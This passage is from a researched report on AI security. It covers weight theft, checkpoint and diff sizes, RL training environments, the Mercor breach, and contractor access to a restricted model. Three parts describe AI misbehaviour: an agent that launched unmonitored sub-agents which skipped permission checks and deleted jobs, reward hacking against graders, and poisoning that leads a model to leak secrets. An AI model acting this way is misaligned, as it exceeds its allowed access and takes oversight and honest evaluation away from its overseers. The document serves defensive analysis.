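A different defence is to check the model's answers for hidden data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a separate, trusted server to recompute each answer from the same random starting number. Tampering shows up as words the model would not normally have chosen. In tests on models of up to 30 billion parameters, this check left so little room for hidden data that they estimate stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the thief could also compress the weights to a sixteenth of their size, it would take about two weeks, so a developer would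 still need to watch for intruders.

### Leaks so far

No theft of a closed frontier model's weights had become public by early December 2026. A theft could still have gone unreported, because a spy agency that stole a model could use it privately for years. The warning that American agencies issued in September 2026, which eSecurity Planet covered, was about distillation.

The known leaks are older and involved models that their developers had already shared. Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them online within about a week. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time.

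Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems. The smaller versions of LLaMA ran on an ordinary computer, so people could use them within days. Those versions stayed valuable for only a few months, because Meta published the better Llama 2 in July 2023. Today's largest models need far more hardware, and their developers don't give the weights to hundreds of outside researchers. The leaks are therefore better evidence of what happens after weights leak than of how likely a theft is now.

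### The case against despair

Some people in the field believe that no company can stop a determined state from stealing its model, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepts much of their argument in his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He agrees that attackers need to succeed only once, that AI systems depend on huge amounts of outside code and equipment, and that a company that tightens security alone may fall behind its competitors.

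But Brundage thinks weights are an exception. They are large, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, so engineers can design a data centre that releases a model's answers without releasing its weights. He compares weights to the private keys that secure internet commerce, which their owners routinely protect even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Governments and companies could share the cost of developing the necessary hardware and software. A developer could then apply the strictest measures to its most sensitive models and keep the rest more convenient to use.

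Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than recreating it, which gets harder as models become more expensive to train. He expects training runs to cost more than Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars. A billion dollars is also the most that RAND's top class of attacker would spend on one operation. If the next model costs two billion dollars to train, a state that could run it would spend half as much to steal it, even in the most expensive theft RAND considers.

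The comparison with private keys also has a weakness, because an owner can cancel a stolen key and issue another, but a developer cannot cancel a stolen copy of its weights. The developer can ban accounts, sue whoever publishes the file and release a better model, but the thief can keep using the old one. One theft is therefore enough for the defence of that model to fail, even if it had worked for years.

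This reply doesn't refute Brundage, because a delay can be very valuable. If open-weight models will match a developer's model within six months, a defence that holds that long protects most of the model's commercial value. If a model's abilities would still be dangerous years later, a delay gives other people time to prepare, for example by fixing the software it could attack. But the developer has to protect the model before the first copy is stolen, which for a dangerous model may mean before anyone has finished testing what it can do.

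## Unreleased models, saved checkpoints and small distilled versions

A frontier model exists as a file of weights long before customers can use it. Delaney and Acharya write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before release. The developer also keeps earlier versions of the model and often sells smaller versions alongside it. These sets of weights differ in size, in how many copies exist and in who would want them.

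### Models that nobody can rent

Anthropic disclosed more about its unreleased models in 2026 than most developers do. Its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Six weeks later, Anthropic explained in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it would not release Mythos Preview to the general public, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

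By then outsiders already knew about the model, because Fortune (2026) had reported on March 26 that a data leak had revealed its existence. A draft announcement described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Readers couldn't run the model from the draft, but they learned that Anthropic had a model worth stealing.

In August Anthropic described another internal model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff use it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains but never intends to release.

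In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of capability, about a month of normal progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Since Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, a gap of a few points probably means little, but Model 2's 12-point lead over Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss. The blogger suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work without trying to give it a full set of general skills.

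#### Why they are worth more

Stealing a public model saves the thief the price of renting it and avoids the developer's rules, but stealing an unreleased one provides abilities that no customer can buy. A rival AI developer has the most to gain, especially from a model that is good at AI research. Delaney and Acharya argue that a country trying to catch up with the leaders would have to steal internal models, because stealing a public one would only make it a fast follower.

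Rivals can't easily get this kind of help by paying to use Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5, either. Its filters detect requests about frontier AI development, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips, and an older model answers those requests instead.

Stealing a model before its release also gives the thief a longer lead. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the public closed models. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5, its first generally available model with ability similar to Mythos Preview's, 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began. If a thief had copied Mythos Preview on that first day, and no other developer had released an equal model in the meantime, the thief would have had about six and a half months before a free alternative appeared, compared with three for a model stolen on the day of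 its public release. For hacking, the thief would have kept an advantage over ordinary customers even after Fable 5's release, because Fable 5 passes most hacking requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says the open-weight model GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a hacker would have little reason to steal Mythos 5. But the post offers this as an opinion, without test results, and Barry's analysis for Epoch found open-weight models six to seven months behind in hacking.

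An internal model can also stop being its developer's best before anyone outside the company sees it. Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 since it described Model 2, so Model 2 may no longer be its best model for research.

Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow, according to ai.rud.is. Stricter identity checks and better defences against distillation make it harder to copy a model's abilities from its answers, which makes theft more attractive by comparison. An unreleased model, however, has no public traffic, so its developer can limit outgoing data much more tightly.

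### One set of weights under two names

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that they have the same weights, though Fable 5 is available to everyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Fable 5's extra safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry, distillation or frontier AI development. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and their *System Card* (2026) describes their weights as identical.

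A thief who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5. Restricting Mythos 5 to vetted partners limits who can use the model without the extra classifiers, but it doesn't limit how many machines hold the weights. Once Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, those included every server that ran it. Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview on far fewer machines, because only a small group of partners used it.

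A stolen model would come without its classifiers, but it would still be trained to refuse some requests. Removing those refusals takes further training. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model, without any safeguards, for testing. This version is more useful than the finished model to someone who wants to commit crimes with it.

### What a checkpoint adds

The 14 bytes that a full training snapshot stores for each parameter have three parts:

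- 2 bytes for the weight in a 16-bit format called BF16, which the computer uses for most calculations
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy, to which the computer adds each correction
- 8 bytes for the optimizer's records, typically two running averages that determine the size and direction of the next correction

The first 2 bytes are enough to run the model and usually to fine-tune it, as Xiaomi did with one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

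The other 12 matter to someone who wants to continue the developer's interrupted run, so only a well-equipped rival or a state would have much use for them. Even without the optimizer's records, such a thief could probably get past the instability that *LLMTailor* warned of by training carefully until the running averages had built up again, so the records are more a convenience than a necessity.

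A base model is more valuable because a distiller would otherwise have to build one. But the leading Chinese developers already have good base models, so they would gain only the difference in quality between theirs and the stolen one.

There is no public case of checkpoint theft to test any of this against. Delaney and Acharya list several security failures at AI companies up to August 2025, none of which involved a stolen checkpoint. In one, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. In 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that contractors had found a way to use Mythos Preview, but they didn't take its weights either.

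### Why copies multiply

Developers save checkpoints to recover from hardware failures and to test the model during training, and each exploratory version adds its own series of checkpoints. RL then spreads copies across more machines, because one group of computers updates the weights and another runs the current model on practice tasks. The second group needs the new weights after every update.

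Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes its free tool for this job in *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026). The training computer uploads a full set of weights to shared online storage at every tenth update, and only the changed weights in between. Each server that runs the model downloads the latest full set and applies the changes. In the version Hugging Face describes, the training computer and every server also keep a spare copy in memory. A run with four servers would therefore have at least eleven copies of the model: two on the training computer, two on each server and one in storage.

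The servers can be in different countries. Fireworks' *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trained its Composer 2 model on three or four clusters around the world. Each cluster rebuilt the weights from shared storage. A thief with access to that storage could do the same, and large downloads of weights would look like normal traffic. Fireworks sells this service, so its account is good evidence that the method works, but not that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google train their best models this way.

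Research clusters can also be hard to monitor. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover any of these agents, and the company noticed the problem only because of the deletions. A thief with the same access might have copied a checkpoint unnoticed, since copying deletes nothing. Anthropic has also acknowledged errors in its security processes during the development of Mythos Preview. It considered these errors tolerable for that model but not for more capable ones.

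### What a series of checkpoints reveals

A thief with several checkpoints from the same model can compare them for clues about how it was trained. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning (RL) left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. A thief with the checkpoints from before and after each stage could therefore probably tell which stage used RL.

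It would be much harder to work out which RL method the developer used. One method, KTO, left 96% of the weights unchanged in one model and 81.2% in another, and the results for most other methods fall in or near that range. The data would also be difficult to identify. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance. The overlap also exceeded chance when they changed the data or even the RL method, so the pattern of changes evidently depends partly on the starting model.

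Checkpoints from consecutive training steps might also let a thief roughly estimate the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each correction to the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that the share of weights that change in one step depends mainly on this setting, and a thief could measure that share by comparing the checkpoints.

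None of this would give a thief the training data, the practice tasks or the lessons of failed experiments. The evidence is limited, though, because Mukherjee and colleagues were not trying to recover a training recipe. Fully open series such as Olmo 3 are also a poor test, because their developers publish the data and code, so nobody has to infer them.

### The small difference between two large files

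RL leaves most weights unchanged, so a thief who already has the earlier version of a model can get the later one by copying only the changes. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the small number of changed weights to rounding. BF16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight is rounded away. For a typical weight of 0.019, that threshold is about 0.00007. A single RL step usually produces a change of about 0.000003, roughly 1/25 of the threshold.

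The more precise 32-bit copy preserves these small changes, which can add up over many steps and eventually alter the 16-bit weight. But in any one step, about 99% of the 16-bit weights stay exactly the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar share for a 30-billion-parameter model, but found that almost all of the model's 32-bit weights changed at each step. The saving therefore applies to a thief who wants to run the model, but not to one who wants the full training snapshot.

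DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a useful example because DeepSeek made it from its V3 base model using RL alone. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of the weights were the same in both. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters changed to the same extent. A simple way to store the changes is to list the new values and use one bit per weight to mark which ones are new:

size of the changes = 140 billion changed weights × 2 bytes + 1 trillion bits = 280 GB + 125 GB = 405 GB

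That is about a fifth of the full 2 terabytes. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because Mukherjee and colleagues counted values as equal if they differed by 0.00001 or less.

| What the thief copies | Approximate size | What the thief already needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full training snapshot | 14 TB | A training cluster, code and data |
| Weights only | 2 TB | Hardware to run the model |
| Changes after supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 to 2 TB | The exact base model |
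| Changes after RL alone | 405 GB | The exact base model |
| Changes after one RL step | 20 GB | The weights from the previous step |

The last row assumes a hundredfold reduction, which Miahi and Belilovsky achieved for a 7-billion-parameter model (from 14 GB to 140 MB). Fireworks measured a roughly fiftyfold reduction for a checkpoint of about 1 terabyte.

The saving is much smaller for a typical commercial model than for R1-Zero. Most developers use supervised fine-tuning before RL, and that stage changes nearly every weight, so a thief who had only the base model would have to copy almost as much data as the whole file contains.

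Size matters because Anthropic and others limit outgoing data to protect their weights. At 1 megabit per second, the 405 GB of changes would take 38 days to copy, compared with 185 days for the full file. But the changes are useless without the exact model they apply to, so a developer that keeps its base model secret also protects every later version from this kind of theft.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model has no such protection, because anyone can download the original model. The company can keep only its changes secret, and these may be very small if it uses LoRA, a method that trains only a compact set of adjustments.

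### Small distilled models

Developers' distilled models are easier to steal than their largest models. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB, compared with 810 GB for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Under an upload limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief could copy the smaller file in about 31 hours, so a limit that works well for a frontier model would do little to protect a distilled one. An individual or a small criminal group could also afford to run the smaller model.

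Small models may also be on more machines, because developers use them for supporting tasks. For example, Anthropic uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to rewrite some of the text that Fable 5 produces between steps of a task, which makes that text less useful for distillation. Redwood Research's plan for limiting uploads places a weaker model outside the protected data centre.

It is often unclear which commercial models are distilled. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5, but this doesn't establish that Sonnet was distilled from Opus. A developer that distils its own model can use the full reasoning traces and next-token probabilities that it hides from customers, so its small model may retain more of the larger one's ability than an outsider's copy would.

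Even so, most thieves would have little reason to take a small distilled model. It is less capable than its teacher, customers can usually rent it cheaply, and free models of the same size are plentiful. The main exception is a small model with a rare skill. Distillation can greatly improve a small model in one area, as it did for Xiaomi's Qwen model in office work. If a developer trained one to find software flaws, it could be dangerous and easy to carry away, and would need much stronger protection than its size suggests.

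## Training data and practice tasks held by contractors

A developer can keep its weights inside its own data centres, but it buys much of its training material from other companies. Those companies hire thousands of freelance experts to write questions, answers and practice tasks, so people the developer has never met handle part of its pipeline. In spring 2026, intruders broke into Mercor, one of these suppliers. Around the same time, contractors working for Anthropic's suppliers got hold of a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners.

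### A bug-fixing task from start to score

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for a newsletter published by Epoch AI. They describe a common kind of reinforcement-learning (RL) environment built from a git repository, which is a folder of code with a record of every past change. Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing bugs. One task might have these parts:

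- The starting files are a calendar program, saved at a point when it wrongly rejects February 29 in leap years.
- The tools let the model search the files, edit them and run the program on a sealed-off virtual computer.
- The hidden tests are short programs that the model can't see. Some check that the calendar now accepts February 29, 2028, and others check that everything that worked before still works.
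- The score is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any of them.

The model reads a short description of the bug, changes the code and submits it, and the grader runs the tests. The developer has the model attempt the same task many times, because common training methods learn by comparing attempts. In a simplified form:

training signal for an attempt = its score − the average score of all attempts

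If 4 of 64 attempts succeed, the average score is about 0.06. Each success gets a signal of 0.94 and each failure gets −0.06, so training makes the successful approach more likely. If all 64 fail or all succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. One said a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

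The grader is the hard part to build, because a model may find a way to pass without solving the task. If the repository still contains later changes, for example, the model can copy the programmers' own fix. Developers call this reward hacking, and the interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for such loopholes.

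Most office work can't be checked by an automated test, so developers pay experts to write down what a good answer contains. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it. Another AI model can use such criteria to score thousands of attempts.

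### What developers pay

More than 35 companies sell RL environments, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge sell them too. Most of the available prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple replica of a website | About $20,000 |
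| Faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

A replica of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost. A coding environment often has only one task, because preparing a repository is fairly cheap. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas to train its ChatGPT agent. At $20,000 each, every hundred replicas would cost $2 million.

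Nobody publishes an industry total, but the available figures suggest rapid growth. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Spent entirely on tasks at the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

Mercor's growth is another indication. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an interviewer says Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that the company was discussing a $20 billion valuation in July 2026, double its October 2025 valuation. But Mercor's revenue isn't a direct measure of spending on environments, because the company also sells other expert work. Dina also notes that the figure is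 gross revenue, which presumably includes what Mercor pays its experts.

These sums are still small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 figure.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so a single break-in could expose the plans of several competitors.

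The attackers got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, a free third-party library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in the library. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the code collected login credentials. Users typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), published by the state of Massachusetts, an intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from March 24 to March 30 and downloaded data.

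#### What the intruder took

Mercor has confirmed much less than the hackers claim. In its June update, Mercor (2026) said the breach affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, but no employee data. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers run the work on their own platforms.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Mercor did not answer her specific questions about the gang's claims.

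If the 4-terabyte figure is right, the intruder took twice as much data as the full weights of a trillion-parameter model. Moving it out in seven days would require an average speed of about 53 megabits per second. An AI developer might limit outbound transfers from its own data centre to a fiftieth of that speed, but the limit would not protect files stored at a supplier.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, people suing Mercor allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims in the lawsuits, but 科技迷M reports that a Mercor job offer required the worker to install monitoring software, so the company plausibly held such screenshots. The alleged loss of screenshots is the most worrying for AI developers because a screenshot of someone working on a customer's platform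 could show a task and its grading criteria even if Mercor had never stored the task itself, though nobody has confirmed that any of the stolen images did.

#### How the AI companies reacted

*Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action affects more than 40,000 people. That figure is consistent with Mercor's phrase "very limited subset", since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

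Accounts of the commercial damage differ. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months, but the headline of Dina's July article says Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. Meta may have returned, or Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab. Either way, the breach evidently did little lasting harm to Mercor's business. Its customers may have concluded that they lost little in the breach, or that they couldn't easily replace such a large supplier.

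### Contractors who reached Mythos Preview

A supplier's workers can also misuse the access a developer gives them. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August account, reports that the contractors used models outside their assigned work. Access remained possible for several weeks, and included Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks.

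Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors took no weights and didn't reach customer data or Anthropic's core networks, but they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The blogger thezvi considers misuse for biological weapons unlikely and worries far more that someone used the key for distillation. There is no public evidence that anyone collected Mythos Preview's answers for training, and no published count of the exchanges.

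Reporters had described a similar incident in April. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report about a private group on the chat service Discord. The group began using Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it, and one member was a contractor for Anthropic. They guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the location was a web address and that Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

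The two accounts may describe the same incident. Both involve contractors, a supplier's access and about two weeks in April. But the method was a guessed address in one account and a key obtained through a flaw in the other, so the connection is unproven.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the material from Mercor became useful within about two weeks of the break-in, for a purpose unrelated to training a model. The group needed only a hint about how Anthropic names things and a member with a contractor's access, not chips or engineers. This also suggests that information about customers can be harmful even if it contains none of their training data.

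#### Whose platform should hold the work

These incidents show that developers face a tradeoff in choosing whose platform contractors use. If contractors work on the supplier's platform, a break-in at the supplier can expose the tasks. Mercor says its customers' own platforms limited the damage in March. But Anthropic's contractors found the API key through Anthropic's own platforms for collecting human feedback, so bringing the work in-house protected the data from a break-in at the supplier while giving outsiders a way to reach the models.

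About 50,000 outsiders could use those Anthropic platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and the suppliers, not Anthropic, vetted them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the suppliers before April 2026. A spy or competitor could do the same to read the practice tasks, which contractors have to see to write them.

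Suppliers hide some information from their workers. On the project that 科技迷M describes, managers called the customer only "the client" and didn't explain what the work was for. This keeps an individual worker from learning much about a developer's plans, but it offers little protection against someone who breaks into the supplier's records and can see every project at once.

### What a stolen environment is worth

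An environment works with any suitable model. For example, a grader that runs tests on a calendar program works the same way regardless of who trained the model that repaired the program. This makes an environment much easier to reuse than a set of changes to one model's weights.

The thief still has to pay for training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task. Adding the usual price of a task gives the full cost of using it:

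cost = $200 to $2,000 for the task + $2,400 for computing = $2,600 to $4,400

Stealing the task would therefore save between 8% and 45% of the cost. For one of the rare $20,000 tasks, the saving would be almost 90%. Theft makes the most sense for a company that already has chips and a working RL system but has trouble getting good, difficult tasks. Such a company could probably start using stolen tasks within weeks. A criminal gang would more likely threaten to publish them.

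#### When a task wears out

A task loses its value to a developer as the developer's model learns to solve it, but a thief with a weaker model may still find it useful. If the developer's model succeeds 70% of the time and the thief's succeeds 5% of the time, the thief can train on a task that the developer is about to discard. Old tasks therefore deserve some protection too.

A stolen task can also be too hard for the thief's model. A model with a 2% success rate has about a 73% chance of solving a task at least once in 64 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance falls to about 6%, so the model would learn nothing from most such tasks. A company in that position would do better to steal records of successful attempts and fine-tune its model on them. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to be more interested in this kind of fine-tuning than in RL, because RL is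 difficult to run at scale.

#### Why the grader matters more than the question

In a coding task such as "fix the leap-year bug", the hidden tests are worth more than the prompt. Anyone can write the prompt, but someone has already found and closed the loopholes in the tests. A thief who has the tests can check an unlimited number of attempts, including attempts by another company's model, and keep the successful ones as training data, without having to build a grader first.

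Developers also keep some tasks out of training to test whether a model has learned a general skill or just memorised its practice tasks. A thief could use these held-out tests to find out which changes to its own training are effective. If the thief published the tests, the owner's future models might be trained on the answers and then get misleadingly high scores.

Developers can't rely on filters to keep stolen tests out of their training data. thezvi reports that Anthropic trained several models on published transcripts from research into AI deception that it had meant to exclude. Other websites had copied the transcripts before they carried the marker text that filters look for, and Anthropic's filters were misconfigured for several generations of models. Stolen tests could also spread across websites without marker text.

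#### Reading a developer's plans

A competitor that saw a large batch of tasks built around tax software could infer that the developer is preparing an agent for accountants. It could then start work on its own agent months before the release, without running any of the tasks. Barber and Denain list keeping priorities confidential among the reasons developers build environments themselves, so developers evidently take this risk seriously. The information loses its value sooner than the tasks do, because customers will learn what the product does on the day it launches.

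### Other kinds of training data

No study has measured what each kind of data would be worth to a thief. The following ranking is a judgement based on how hard the data is to replace and what someone could do with it.

| Data | Value to a thief | What the thief needs | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | Low | A cluster large enough to train a base model | Years, but competitors can collect it too |
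| Task descriptions without graders | Low to moderate | Staff who can write graders | Until the thief's model solves the tasks |
| Expert-written answers | Moderate, higher in specialised fields | A base model and hardware for fine-tuning | Until models write equally good answers |
| Users' conversations | High | A way to produce good answers, or a victim to blackmail | Months or years for training, longer for personal secrets |
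| Graders and held-out tests | High | A fairly capable model and hardware to run its attempts | Until models solve the tasks or the tests become public |
| Filtering recipes | High for their size | Raw data, engineers and a training cluster | Probably several generations of models |

Raw web text is the training data least worth stealing because a thief can collect it from the public web or download a cleaned collection such as Olmo 3's. The recipes for filtering it are harder to replace, and they are better classed as research know-how.

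Expert data is expensive because each item takes hours of a specialist's time, and checking it takes more. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A thief who takes a finished, reviewed collection avoids both problems. Expert answers are also the easiest kind of valuable data to use, because a company can fine-tune a model on them without building environments.

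Users' conversations are valuable because they record what people ask for, which a hired expert has to guess. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, an AI coding company that can build training tasks from how customers use its product. Developers store most of this data themselves, but contractors see some of it. On one Mercor project, workers graded real conversations, many of which appeared to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Such conversations would also be useful to criminals if they contained names, medical details or passwords.

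### Buying instead of stealing

A rival may not need to steal any of this, because the same suppliers will sell it similar tasks. Suppliers sell many environments without exclusive rights, and a specialist who writes legal questions for one developer can write new ones for another. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win customers there, including Chinese AI developers. At the usual prices, 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford that, and buying the tasks carries no risk of prosecution.

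This is a strong argument against treating every practice task as a secret. It applies best to ordinary coding exercises and replicas of popular websites, which many suppliers can produce. Even with these, a buyer can't be sure of matching the quality of a leading developer's collection. A researcher at one AI company told Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because their builders make buggy copies of websites. Someone who stole from a leading developer would get environments that it had already tested and found worth using.

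Exclusive environments are a better target. If a package costs $400,000 without exclusive rights, a developer would pay $1.6 million to $2 million to keep it from competitors. Part of the difference compensates the supplier for lost sales, so it isn't a precise measure of the value of secrecy. Still, a developer would pay the higher price only if it expected to lose something by competitors having the same tasks.

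Some material isn't for sale. Developers build tasks from their own employees' work and users' requests, and one founder said developers had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house. They also have no reason to sell their held-out tests. A rival that wants such material can only steal it, build its own, or hire people who know how the originals work.

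## Research know-how: RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights

A researcher who moves between AI companies takes along years of experience of what works, and some of the most valuable parts could be explained in a short conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by RAND on July 20, 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would have to do to keep a given insight from a given class of attacker. They leave the company to decide which insights are worth protecting.

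### From new architectures to better prompts

RAND sorts algorithmic insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply:

- Training insights concern the first large training run and the preparations for it. Examples are new architectures, better optimizers, methods of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power.
- Post-training insights improve a base model, usually at low cost. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers.
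- Inference and deployment insights make a trained model cheaper to run or more useful. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the text and a large one checks it, which is faster than having the large model write everything.

The definition leaves out weights, raw datasets and most public knowledge. Insights include a secret method of cleaning web pages, for example, but not the cleaned pages.

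How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it, and how much of it outsiders can observe. Its value to a thief depends on its transferability (how easily it works in other models or on other hardware) and its shelf life (how long before the field moves past it or somebody else discovers it).

Xiaomi's change of optimizer partway through training is an example of an insight small enough for an engineer to leak from memory. The engineers running the training had to know about it, and it was also in the code, but a customer could hardly have detected it from the model's answers. It probably transfers well, since other developers of large models could try the same change, but it stopped being a secret when Xiaomi published it. Reasoning models were much easier to observe, since anyone could see that they spent time thinking before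 they answered.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They base this judgement on examples, because RAND didn't try to measure what any insight was worth. But insights are too small for bandwidth limits to protect. Under a limit of 1 megabit per second, a ten-page description of a training recipe, about 30,000 characters, would take a quarter of a second to send, while a 2-terabyte set of weights would take half a year.

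### Twenty experts and 44 kinds of attack

RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would help. RAND converted their yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale. It then compared the attackers' apparent strength with the defences at each security level to find levels that were too weak or too strict. It also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

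Like RAND's 2024 report on model weights, the study relies on informed guesses. Readers can't check how closely the experts agreed, because the appendix that should contain the full scores covers a different subject. RAND lists only one of the 20 as an expert in AI research, so the group was much better qualified to judge how spies steal secrets than how strict security would affect a research team.

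Of the 44 attack vectors in the study, 38 come from the 2024 report and six are new:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building, for example with a long-range microphone
- cameras or microphones hidden inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person
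- poisoned training data that makes a model copy secrets to a less protected place

All but the last of these work because an insight can be small enough to see, hear or remember. RAND cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers captured sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking, about half the time within 15 minutes. The companies weren't AI developers, but an open-plan research office has much the same weakness.

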